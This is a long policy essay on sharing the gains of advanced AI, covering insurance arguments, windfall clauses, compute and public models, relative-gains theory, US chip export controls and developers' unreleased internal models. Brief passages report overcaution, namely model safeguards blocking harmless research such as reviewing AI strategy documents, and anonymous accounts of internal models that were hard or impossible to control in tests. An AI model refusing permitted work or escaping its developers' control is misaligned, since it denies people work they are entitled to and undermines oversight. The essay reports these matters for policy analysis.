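Uncertainty about who will win gives even selfish people a reason to support sharing. Nobody knows for sure who will build superintelligent AI, or where. Most people gain much less from a second million dollars than from the first, so they would be better off with a guaranteed share than with a small chance of everything. The guaranteed share would act as insurance, much like the insurance that Korinek and Stiglitz say workers lack. This reason to share weakens as it becomes clearer who will win, because the likely winners then need less insurance. By late 2026 a few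 American companies already had good reason to think they would be among the winners, so anyone who wants their agreement should ask for it early.

### Are the benefits already compensation?

A developer might reply that the girl in Azerbaijan will benefit anyway, through better medicines and cheaper goods. Bostrom and colleagues partly agree. They warn that making innovators pay for the harm they may cause others, while ignoring the benefits they bring others, could give them worse incentives than ignoring both.

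But everyone bears the same risk, while the benefits depend on money and access. Suppose the risk costs each person the equivalent of $10,000, and AI brings benefits worth $100,000 to each insider, $20,000 to each paying user and $8,000 to everyone else. The average benefit is $11,200, so humanity gains overall, but the 80% of people in the last group each lose $2,000 on balance. Compensating them fully would take a little over half of the other groups' combined net gain.

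The benefits people get through the market should therefore count towards what developers owe them, but they don't automatically cover all of it. Whether they are enough has to be checked for each group separately, as with any claim that everyone gains.

Money alone may not be the right compensation. Bostrom and colleagues think people should keep some power as well as some wealth. They argue that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. A monthly payment doesn't provide that control if whoever pays it can stop it.

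Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, object to both basic income and promises to share profits because, by the time such schemes are needed, the people who control the AI economy may be powerful enough to avoid paying. They add that governments funded by AI companies instead of workers' taxes may have less reason to listen to citizens. Huang and Manning prefer to spread skills and productive assets before advanced AI arrives, and compare this with the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education and loans for homes and businesses.

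They somewhat overstate how reliably concentrated wealth escapes redistribution. Their examples include the robber barons, American industrialists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States passed its first antitrust law in 1890 and a lasting income tax in 1913. Still, those reforms took decades, and the industrialists needed millions of workers. If AI removes that need, workers lose much of their bargaining power, which is a good reason to share ownership early.

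### What could be shared

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, is the most detailed comparison of ways to share the benefits of AI. It divides the options into sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money those systems earn. The table breaks these down further and adds publicly funded models.

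| Instrument | What recipients get | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from windfall profits | Money to spend on anything | Proposals, and one company's cap on investors' returns |
| Shares of compute | Capacity to run or train models | National programmes, mostly in rich countries |
| Public models | A model that no company can withdraw | Research and language models, none at today's frontier |
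| Subsidised access | Cheaper use of existing models | Free versions and small export loans |
| Transfers to poorer countries | Internet connections, training, local applications | Scattered pledges, mostly small |

Under a Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold. The promise costs little when the company makes it, because few investors expect profits that large. But a high threshold also means that people may wait a long time for a small payment. If the threshold were 1% of world output, or $810 billion on 2017 figures, a company that made $1 trillion in profit in a year and gave away half of everything above the threshold would pay out $95 billion, or $12.50 per person worldwide.

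OpenAI started with a similar model, which capped investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop this model to attract investors. Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to share profits above a threshold. A windfall clause needs to be legally binding from the start, because it is weak insurance if the company can drop it when it becomes expensive.

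A public fund that owned shares in AI companies would avoid some of these problems. It would pay out as the companies grew, without waiting for a threshold, and its value would rise with the disruption they cause. Buying early matters because a 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion costs $50 billion, and the same stake would cost $500 billion if the company's value grew tenfold. But the government could lose its money if the company failed. Norway faced less risk with its oil fund, which Huang and Manning offer as a model, because the state had asserted its rights over the oil and could tax the profits at 78%.

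Huang and Manning suggest treating compute as a public utility, with a basic allocation for every citizen and organisation. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, roughly one for every 540 people. Sharing all of it equally would give each person about 80 minutes of chip time a month, and sharing 1% would give each about 49 seconds. One chip can serve many users at once, so even 49 seconds would be of some use, but it wouldn't run an agent for long.

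Most people also couldn't do much with raw chip time. Dennis and colleagues point out that compute is of limited value without data and trained staff, and that in 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there. If people could sell their allocations, many would, and the scheme would turn into a cash payment. Compute therefore makes more sense as a grant to universities, hospitals and local developers than as an individual entitlement. Cloud access has the further advantage that the provider can adjust it and check for dangerous uses, but the provider can also cut it off.

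**Public models.** Anyone can download open weights for free, but running them costs money. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compares open models to a free library so large that nobody can find a book without hiring a private guide. Open models are also harder to improve because their users' conversations are scattered among the many companies that host them, while closed developers can learn from their own users' conversations.

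Tan and colleagues want public institutions to pay for running and improving models as well as training them. Public institutions already have a fair amount of experience supporting training. The BigScience project trained its BLOOM model on a French public supercomputer, and European projects have used public machines to build models for Finnish, Swedish, Italian and other languages. These models worked for their languages, but the projects divided limited resources so finely that none had enough compute to reach the frontier. European projects are now moving towards models that cover many languages at once.

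A public model works well as a guaranteed minimum because a tax office or school can rely on it for years, but it is a poor way to provide frontier access unless governments pool far more compute than they have so far.

**Subsidised access.** Governments can pay part of the cost, as donors do with vaccines for poorer countries, or developers can charge less where incomes are lower. In early 2025, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to read a million tokens and write a million cost $18, about 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. The same work on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much better model, costs $12 at its late-2026 price, or about 6% and 11% of those same amounts.

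Falling prices partly support the objection that sharing schemes are unnecessary because the market will spread AI anyway. The market probably will spread older capabilities, but the objection is weaker for heavy use, and it fails for the roughly one-third of people worldwide who lack reliable internet access.

Netflix and Microsoft charge less in poorer countries because it is profitable, and AI developers could do the same. But a developer short of chips might have to turn away full-price customers to serve discounted ones. Some rich customers would also use software that disguises their location to get the discount. Public subsidies avoid the first problem by paying the developer in full, but the sums have been tiny. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export bank approved nearly $8 million of finance for other countries to buy American AI.

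**Transfers to poorer countries.** For people who are offline, money for electricity and networks has to come first. In sub-Saharan Africa, 37% of people were online in 2023, and one study found that 47% of people in cities and 12% in the countryside had internet access. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with this infrastructure and with applications for health, education and farming, because they are useful however AI develops and carry little risk of misuse.

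The UN's advisory body on AI proposed a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide", according to a United Nations report on voluntary financing. The fund would help countries reach a minimum capacity to adapt and build models for local needs. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development agency, proposed an international hub for technical assistance, modelled on an existing one for climate technology. Funding has been modest so far. A British-led group of donors committed $100 million to AI development in Africa in 2023, less than 10 cents per African. Foreign aid in general gives little reason for optimism, since only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target of 0.7% of national income that year.

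### Gifts with conditions

Sharing can also increase dependence. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the UN treats the spread of AI as inevitable and relies on private investment, which may tie poorer countries more closely to infrastructure in rich ones. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around shared benefits may be worse off if the donor withdraws them than if it had never received them. The foreign partners who lost Mythos 5 in June experienced this problem on a small scale.

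Donors may want something in return. Dennis and colleagues describe bargains in which countries get access to AI if they accept common safety standards, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. Such bargains could make everyone safer, and they give powerful states a selfish reason to share. Those states could also use the same leverage to win votes at the UN or contracts for their own companies.

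The conditions a donor can fairly attach to sharing depend on why the recipient has a claim. If sharing is a gift, the donor has a lot of freedom to set terms. If it is compensation for a risk that the donor's companies impose, the donor owes it and can't fairly demand favors in return. A condition that lowers the shared risk, such as keeping dangerous models away from criminals, is still reasonable because it protects the recipients too. A demand for diplomatic support isn't reasonable, because people in the recipient country bear the same risk however their government votes.

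## Gaps between states: relative and absolute gains

A state may refuse a deal that would make it richer because the deal would enrich a rival more. In international relations, what a state gets from a deal is its absolute gain, and how much more or less it gets than its rivals is its relative gain. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* explains that because a country can spend new wealth on its military as well as on schools, a state offered a very lopsided trade agreement may prefer no trade at all.

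*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states try to preserve their relative power for their own safety, because no central authority will protect them. This worry is different from envy and doesn't require ambition. If the insiders in the invented example were a country and everyone else were its military rivals, Policy A would alarm the rivals even though it gave them more hours.

### A rival's larger gain

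The political scientist Joseph Grieco made the best-known case for taking relative gains seriously in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He was criticising scholars who thought international institutions could get states to cooperate. Grieco argued that a state's main aim in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities, so it will refuse or leave an arrangement if it expects its partners to gain more, even if its own gains would be large.

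Grieco also expressed this as a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines:

U = V − k(W − V)

The value of a deal to a state is U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the gap between them matters to the state. Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies. In Lieshout's example, a state would gain 25 and its partner 60. If k is 0.7, the deal is worth 0.5 to the state, which accepts. If k is 1, the deal is worth −10 and the state refuses.

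Lieshout objects that the formula doesn't match Grieco's own words, which imply that a state should refuse any deal from which its partner gains more. The criticism of Grieco's consistency is fair, but the formula seems more realistic than his words, since states often sign uneven deals.

Lieshout's other, more serious objection is that Grieco neglects what would happen without the deal. A state may dislike an alliance that benefits its partner far more, and still join because the alliance saves it from destruction. This is again the problem of choosing a baseline. If a country refuses to sell chips to a rival, and the rival buys similar chips elsewhere, the country loses money without preventing the rival's gain.

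### More than two states

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepted that relative gains can prevent two states from cooperating, but found that they matter much less when more states compete.

Grieco's formula can illustrate why, if we let W be the average gain of all the other states. Suppose k is 1 and there are eleven states. One gains 25 from a deal, its partner gains 60, and the other nine gain nothing. The average gain of the other ten is 6, so the deal is worth 25 − (6 − 25), or 44, to the first state. It falls behind its partner but moves ahead of everyone else. If it refuses, its partner may sign with one of the other nine, and then the first state falls behind both.

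The average assumes that a state worries about all the others equally. If it fears only its partner, nine other harmless states make no difference. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco complained that Snidal had used assumptions to avoid the argument instead of answering it, and Snidal offered another proof that didn't need the disputed assumptions. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) still thought the result depended on two inaccurate assumptions.

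Snidal himself acknowledged that relative gains can still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states are much more central than the rest. This qualification is more important for frontier AI because the United States and China control most of the world's AI infrastructure. His result is therefore little reassurance about relations between those two countries. It is more reassuring about a country like Thailand, which has many possible partners and little reason to measure itself against the United States.

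### When force is cheap

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributes states' worry about relative gains to the constraints they face, without assuming that they care about gaps for their own sake. A state that wants only to be better off still has to worry about a rival's larger gain if the rival could use it to attack. The gap matters much less if the losses from fighting would outweigh the benefits.

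Suppose two states have 100 units of resources each, and a deal would give the first 10 more and the second 40 more. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its resources. After the deal, the second state would win 62% of the time. It would get an average of 154.6 of the combined 250 units by fighting, before the costs of war, compared with 140 by keeping the peace.

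So the second state attacks if war would cost it less than 14.6. The first state could then expect at most 95.4, less than the 100 it has today, so it should refuse the deal. If war would cost the second state 15 or more, the first can accept and be 10 better off. The second state could also save the deal by handing over 15 units, since both would then have 125 and neither would gain by attacking.

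The political scientist Steven Miller draws on Powell in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024). Miller thinks the two camps disagree about what to assume, so observing how states behave can't settle the debate. In the example above, the first state refuses a profitable deal even though it cares only about its own resources.

Miller also criticises both camps for relying on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither cheated. In his version, each player loses 15 over three rounds if both always cheat and 3 if both cooperate, which seems to favour cooperation. But if one player can eliminate the other in the first round, there are no later rounds in which to gain from cooperating. This is why a possible decisive lead in AI worries governments more than an ordinary trade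 deficit does.

### A thousand times more to share

The technologist Eric Drexler is more optimistic. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argues that AI could expand the world's resources so much that rivals would have little reason to fight over their shares. He measures value on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of a state's resources is worth the same. The table shows these values in natural logarithms for two states that each start with half of the total.

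| | Each side, if they split evenly | A side that takes 90% | The side left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total stays the same | 0 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| The total grows a thousandfold | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 |

If the total is fixed, a state can gain only by taking from the other, but if the total grows a thousandfold, both states gain greatly even if one takes 90%. Taking the larger share adds only 0.59, under 8% of that state's total gain of 7.50. Drexler concludes that securing a substantial share becomes more important than securing the largest one.

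However, taking 90% instead of 50% adds the same 0.59 in both rows, because 90% is always 1.8 times as much as 50%. The other side's loss is also the same in both rows, at 1.61. Whether or not the total had grown, a state would need a better than 73% chance of winning to choose a gamble in which the winner takes 90% over a certain half.

Growth increases how much a war could destroy. Suppose a state values outcomes on a logarithmic scale and is sure it can take 90% unless the attempt starts a war, which would leave each side with half of what it has today. With a fixed total, the attempt is worthwhile if the risk of war is below 46%. If peace would bring thousandfold growth, the risk has to be below about 7%. Drexler mentions the potential losses from conflict as a further reason for cooperation, but on this scale they are the main reason.

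He concedes in a footnote that the scale doesn't reflect how people see such choices. A rise from $100,000 to $200,000 counts the same as one from $100 million to $200 million, but most people would be far more eager for the first. Accounting for this helps his case. If value instead levels off, equaling 1 minus 1/x for someone with x times their starting resources, then taking 90% of the total instead of half is worth 0.44 if the total is fixed and only 0.00044 if it grows a thousandfold.

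That account is plausible for food, housing and medicine, but it fits military power badly. If each side's chance of winning a war is proportional to the square of its resources, as in the example above, a side with 90% of the resources wins about 99% of the time, however large the total is. A government that wants resources for its citizens' comfort therefore has little reason to grab more, while one that wants them for a possible war has as much reason as before.

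The argument also depends on states making a single decision about the whole thousandfold expansion. Drexler says that a series of smaller decisions is different, and he accepts that 50% growth leaves strong incentives for greed. With that growth, an even split would be worth 0.41 to each side on the logarithmic scale, while a 90% share would be worth 0.99, more than twice as much. Governments and companies allocate chips year by year, so their decisions are closer to the smaller kind.

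### Whether a richer rival is a threat

Drexler's case relies on the premise that one side can have far more resources without endangering the other. He states this as a conclusion but does not argue for it in his article.

Nuclear deterrence offers some support for the idea that a state can be secure without matching a stronger rival. Russia has far more nuclear weapons than France, but the extra warheads don't make it safe for Russia to attack France. Some cyber defences work in a similar way. Once a software flaw is repaired, no attacker can exploit it, however many models they run.

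The premise is much less secure while one side is pulling ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models two states, one of which is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI. The other must first decide whether to start a preventive conflict, without knowing how the leader would use its advantage. Suppose the weaker state would lose 20 units of value in a conflict and 100 if it were overpowered. If a conflict would certainly prevent the leader from gaining the advantage, the weaker state should start one whenever it thinks the chance of being overpowered is above 20%. It might do so even if the leader had no hostile plans, so the leader has a strong interest in credibly showing restraint.

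A gap can also matter even if nobody attacks. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) argues that arms affect how states settle disputes as well as who would win a war. Paying for arms also makes peace less attractive to a state, which gives its rival a reason to arm more. A country with much weaker AI might therefore be safe from invasion but still have to spend heavily on defence and give way in disputes over trade or borders.

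Drexler's premise may well be true when both sides already have good defences. But it seems unsafe to assume it during the transition, when one side may have new offensive tools months before the other can defend against them. His argument is therefore a good reason to spread defensive technology early, including to rivals where that doesn't help them attack.

Even if both sides would rather share the gains, each has to trust the other to keep its word. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind. They reason that states whose first priority is survival would prefer joint control to a race that could cause a war or produce AI nobody controls.

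Whether an agreement would last depends partly on how quickly each side could detect cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of cooperation at 1 and compares it with the value of winning a race. Suppose winning is worth 2, losing is worth nothing, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the other side detects cheating quickly, the cheater has about a 50% chance of winning the race that follows. Cheating is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 2, or 0.9, less than cooperating, so both sides should keep the agreement. If slow detection raises the cheater's chance of winning to 90%, cheating is worth 1.62, more than cooperating. In this example, inspections that speed up detection could do more for peace than increasing the total gains to share.

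### Chip export controls

The United States requires companies to get a licence before selling advanced AI chips to China. The government presents this as a security policy, but it is also distributive because it affects who gets scarce compute.

The policy has allowed some sales, including Hopper chips, an older generation from Nvidia. The company sold $2.4 billion of them in its latest quarter. In November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping them anyway and left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). The company's chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics" were changing its market, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

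Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy advanced chips could still rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware abroad* explains. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said posed an "unacceptable risk of diversion". According to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips amid Nvidia scandal* (2026), the department called the rule a "logical extension" of the existing controls on China.

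A government could use Grieco's formula to justify refusing a profitable sale. If a shipment would benefit American companies by $2 billion and Chinese developers by $5 billion, the United States should refuse if k is above two thirds. The United States may not lose the full $2 billion, because chips are scarce and Nvidia may find another buyer, in which case the refusal moves compute from one user to another. If nobody else wanted the chips, refusing would be closer to levelling down, and only the gain in security could justify it.

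The November rule is harder to defend as fair to the five countries. A university in Brazil may have to wait for chips because a Chinese company might rent time in another Brazilian data centre. The requirement isn't a ban, and the department says it wants to promote American technology for legitimate uses. But the department could have required data centres to verify their customers without restricting local users. That would be more precise but harder to enforce, because a Chinese developer could rent through a company registered elsewhere.

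The controls seem to have limited the quantity of AI in China more than its quality. China has far less compute than the United States, but its best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed models. One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. Chip controls do little to prevent this, and Leicht cites reports that distillation partly explains the success of DeepSeek and other fast followers.

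The controls could also weaken over time. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chinese experts accuse American officials of stretching the definition of national security and suggest that the pressure could speed up the shift to Chinese chips. Global Times is state-run and has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it makes sense for a customer who may lose a supplier to invest in another. The United States would then lose the revenue and much of its influence.

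### Electricity in exchange for access

Countries without frontier developers have less reason to worry that the United States will gain more from a deal than they do. Their more immediate worry is losing access, as foreign users did when the June directive took effect. Leicht proposes that American allies offer cheap energy and favourable terms for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of frontier access.

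The guarantee would have some force because the host controls the electricity. If the company broke its promise, it would be left with an expensive data centre and no power. If the US government ordered the company to cut off the host, American companies with money at stake would lobby against the order.

Even a small share of a large site could be valuable. A one-gigawatt site could run about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the January 2026 ratio of chips to electricity. A host that reserved 5% would get 75,000, about twice as many chips as the IndiaAI Mission had in late 2025. The other 95% would serve someone else, so the deal might widen the gap between the host and the United States. But if the host's users would otherwise have no reliable access, the deal would still narrow the gap between them and American users.

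The host's bargaining power depends on having the chips in place. Until they arrive, the US government can refuse an export licence, and the November rule shows that it is willing to impose that obstacle on several countries at once. The host's position is strongest just after the site opens, then weakens as the chips age and it needs licences for new ones. The host would be wise to have the guarantee cover future models and replacement chips from the start.

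Competition between hosts could weaken their position further. If ten countries offer cheap electricity and a developer needs two sites, it can choose whichever countries ask for the least access. The hosts could agree on minimum terms, but each would be tempted to undercut the others. Security is another obstacle, because a developer may not want to store a model's weights where someone could steal them. Leicht notes that many countries haven't started to secure their data centres. A country that does so early can offer developers security as well as electricity.

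Leicht also thinks the American government could give domestic customers priority in using models, much as an earlier proposal, the GAIN Act, would have given domestic buyers the first right to American chips. A host would therefore need a guarantee that still applied when American customers wanted its share of capacity. Without one, it would have traded its electricity for access it could use only when demand was low.

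### An allied project

States could go further and build frontier models together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a US-led project to train frontier models with allied governments and companies. He expects training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states, and thinks a joint project would be more legitimate and less adversarial than one run by a single country or a large technology company.

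Access to advanced chips would be a key reason to join. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The United States and its allies could therefore withhold chips more effectively than they can withhold most nuclear equipment.

If the project shared its models with all its members, it would reduce the gaps between them. A small ally that couldn't train a frontier model alone would get one at the same time as the United States. Members would also have less reason to worry about one another's gains, because they are military allies and would all receive the same model. However, they might still have very different amounts of compute to run it on.

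The gap between members and non-members could grow. If non-members got each model six months later, and the length of task that models can complete doubled every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates, members' models could complete tasks about twice as long as non-members' models could. The project would also turn a world of many states into something closer to two blocs, where Snidal's result is least reassuring. China might see an allied project as a larger threat than several competing American companies, even if the project's members saw it as a way to share.

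Belfield's plan ends with agreements between the project and its adversaries, which could reduce this danger. But if the project waits until it has a large lead to seek these agreements, its adversaries may doubt that it will share anything. Offering inspections and a route to membership at the start would be more credible.

The project's fairness would also depend on its conditions for outsiders. Belfield suggests that only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI should be able to import advanced chips. In principle, any country could meet that requirement by regulating AI properly, so it is fairer than requiring a military alliance. But a poor country may not have the inspectors or laboratories to qualify. Belfield also wants an international agency to check compliance and promote access and benefit-sharing, and this agency could help such a country meet the standard.

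### How states acted in 2025 and 2026

The United States has approved sales of older Hopper chips to China while withholding newer ones. This looks like a compromise that lets American companies earn money while the country keeps its lead. If the United States had cared only about absolute gains, it would have sold China its best chips whenever a sale was profitable, and if it had refused every deal that might help China more than the United States, it probably wouldn't have approved the Hopper sales.

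US policy on chip exports may have been a compromise between officials rather than a considered national strategy. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over how to regulate chip sales. An alleged spying scandal at Nvidia had also put its exports under scrutiny. Nvidia's decision to stop its shipments is even weaker evidence of a national strategy, because the company already had the government's permission to sell.

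The administration announced the November rule in the week that President Trump was due to visit China, while officials prepared for a possible Chinese response. It was evidently willing to risk some of the benefits of better relations to restrict a rival's compute.

The United States was more flexible towards allies. It asked to test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute did, but soon dropped the request. The request fits Grieco's view that even allies care a little about relative position, although the United States may instead have wanted to repair American systems first.

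China's behaviour is harder to interpret. Moonshot and other Chinese companies publish model weights that their American rivals can use. This may not be generosity, since a company that is behind can also gain by giving away what the leader sells. The companies, rather than the state, also made these decisions. Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, reported in July that the Chinese and American governments were both tightening their control over frontier models.

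Rivalry can hinder even work that would make everyone safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research might improve a rival's capabilities or expose sensitive information. A method that makes an AI agent more reliable, for example, could also make it more useful to an army. These risks justify choosing joint projects carefully but not refusing them all, since some research reveals little that would help a rival.

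The evidence fits Powell's account better than a simple choice between absolute and relative gains. The United States has most tightly restricted the newest chips, which could do most for China's military, and has been less restrictive about older chips and friendly governments. The November rule is an exception, because it restricts countries that pose little threat themselves. If the aim is to keep compute from China, the United States should give a Thai hospital or a Brazilian university a quick and predictable way to get American chips.

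## Power over others: when a gap becomes domination

A Brazilian university that gets American chips promptly this year will need replacements in a few years, and officials in Washington will be free to refuse. Even if they never do, the university has a reason to avoid offending them. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of dependence domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in their affairs at will, whether or not that person ever uses it.

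Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may get everything he asks for, but only as long as the master stays kind, so he has to watch the master's moods and keep him happy. Other kinds of power aren't domination. A tax inspector, for example, takes people's money, but under rules that they can challenge in court and change through elections.

Elizabeth Anderson argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that egalitarians had become too interested in compensating people for bad luck. In her view, the aim of equality is to end oppression and let people deal with one another as equals, a position now called relational equality. It permits unequal shares, provided they don't let some people dominate others.

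A complaint about domination is different from a complaint about shares. Under Policy B, most people get 12 hours of AI a month. Suppose that in one case the law guarantees those hours and three competing companies supply them, while in another a single company provides them as a favour and can stop at any time. The Pareto test, the priority view and the difference principle, applied to hours alone, rank the two arrangements equally because the hours are the same. Pettit and Anderson would object only to the second.

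The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that someone with a reliably kind master loses little freedom, because the loss depends on how likely the master is to interfere. The objection is reasonable if we know that likelihood, but users of AI know little about how a developer will behave in five years. Dependence can also change how people act even if nobody ever interferes with them.

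### How far ahead internal models are

Developers can use their own models before the public gets them. With Mythos Preview in 2026, the gap lasted at least 63 days, until a public model of the same class came out.

In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The gap was fairly small. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's disclosure, describes Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic also said it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release, so an unreleased model is not always one it is hoarding.

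OpenAI gained more from its head start with Astra. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding product Codex, wrote in September that before its general release, Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that staff became so much more productive that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months.

By November, the gap seems to have grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

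These sources were anonymous, and their descriptions are hard to convert into months or test scores. But there is also public evidence of what such models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the gap will probably keep growing. Releasing a model takes much work on safeguards, legal questions and general features that a developer's own researchers don't need. Patel expects this work to look less worthwhile to a company that thinks it can earn much more by reaching superintelligence first. Companies may also fear a political reaction if each release threatens another group of jobs.

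Developers have to pay for their chips, which gives them a reason to sell access to their frontier models. But they could instead sell older models or finished products. Mills describes a proposal in which frontier models would stay inside the leading companies and outsiders would benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. The public might benefit greatly from this, for example by getting better medicines sooner. It would still be in much the same position as the slave with the kind master, because it would depend entirely on what the companies chose to provide.

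### Two times or sixty times

Insiders' advantage could grow even if the lag stays the same, as with closed models' lead over open-weight ones. *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about people outside the leading developers who are trying to make AI safer, such as auditors and safety researchers. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal models.
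2. The speed-up that the best models give to research will grow faster than exponentially.
3. So the same lag will put outsiders at a growing disadvantage, which could rise from about 2 times to 60 times.
4. Outsiders will have billions of dollars to spend on AI labour.
5. So giving them the best internal models might do more good than multiplying their staff by ten.

The post takes its speed-ups from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress. The insiders' advantage is the speed-up from the best internal model divided by the speed-up from an older one.

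| Forecast date | Speed-up from the best internal model | Advantage with a three-month lag | Advantage with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 25 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 20 times | 189 times |

The figure of 60 is about midway, in proportional terms, between the two advantages for May 2029.

Step 2 is essential. In the forecast, the speed-up doubles about every three weeks in the spring of 2029, so a three-month lag would give insiders a much larger advantage than the 1.4 times they would always have if it doubled every six months. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* similarly argues that staff at AI companies learn about new research before outsiders do, and that a two-month head start could give them much more information when progress is faster.

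So far, the speed-up from AI is small. In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That implies less than a twofold advantage even over researchers with no AI. For now, ten times the staff would probably be worth much more than access to internal models. Anthropic later found that Claude Fable 5.1's effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends.

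OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. Liberty reports that in mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. This measures how much the agents worked, and research doesn't necessarily go three or four times faster as a result. None of these figures cover the stronger models that insiders described in November.

According to the post, the table probably overstates the gap, because AI speeds up outsiders' work less than it speeds up software research. Suppose a fifth of an auditor's work, such as interviewing staff and waiting for documents, takes as long as ever. A model that speeds up the rest ninefold makes the whole job 3.5 times faster, and one that speeds up the rest 1,700-fold makes it 5 times faster. The better model's advantage falls from 189-fold to 1.4-fold.

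Delays in auditors' work make access less valuable to them, which is bad for oversight. If the developer's research has fewer such delays, it could speed up 20-fold or 100-fold while the auditors, using the same model, speed up fivefold. The auditors would then need the developer to slow down as well as share its model.

The argument about the direction of change is convincing. The figure of 60 depends on a forecast for a few months in 2029 and on outsiders' work having almost no bottlenecks, so it is better treated as one scenario than as an estimate.

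### Outside researchers' dependence on developers

Outside researchers need access both to study a model and to use it for their own work. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposes a scheme for studying models that would give researchers the minimum access their research requires. Such research may involve retraining a model or looking at its internal workings. Researchers who use a model for their own work mainly need the same quality and quantity of access as the developer's staff.

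Safeguards can get in the way of both outside research and the testing of models. *Model access for third-parties* suggests they are unlikely to matter much, but several researchers disagreed in the comments. They reported that Fable's safeguards had blocked harmless work, including reviewing documents on AI strategy. Apollo, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, had no access to Fable without its restrictions on AI research. By contrast, OpenAI gave another evaluator, METR, access to GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for testing before release.

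The same discussion shows how dependence can affect people whom nobody has threatened. One commenter thought METR had a good reason not to disclose any special access, because disclosure would lead other groups to ask developers for the same thing, and evaluators were "relying solely on their goodwill". Others strongly objected that safety organisations shouldn't make the developers' arguments for them. The first commenter may be right about tactics, but an inspector who depends on a company's goodwill is in a poor position to criticise it. Pettit's concern about the slave who watches his master's moods applies here, even if the developers have behaved well.

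### How a small group could seize power

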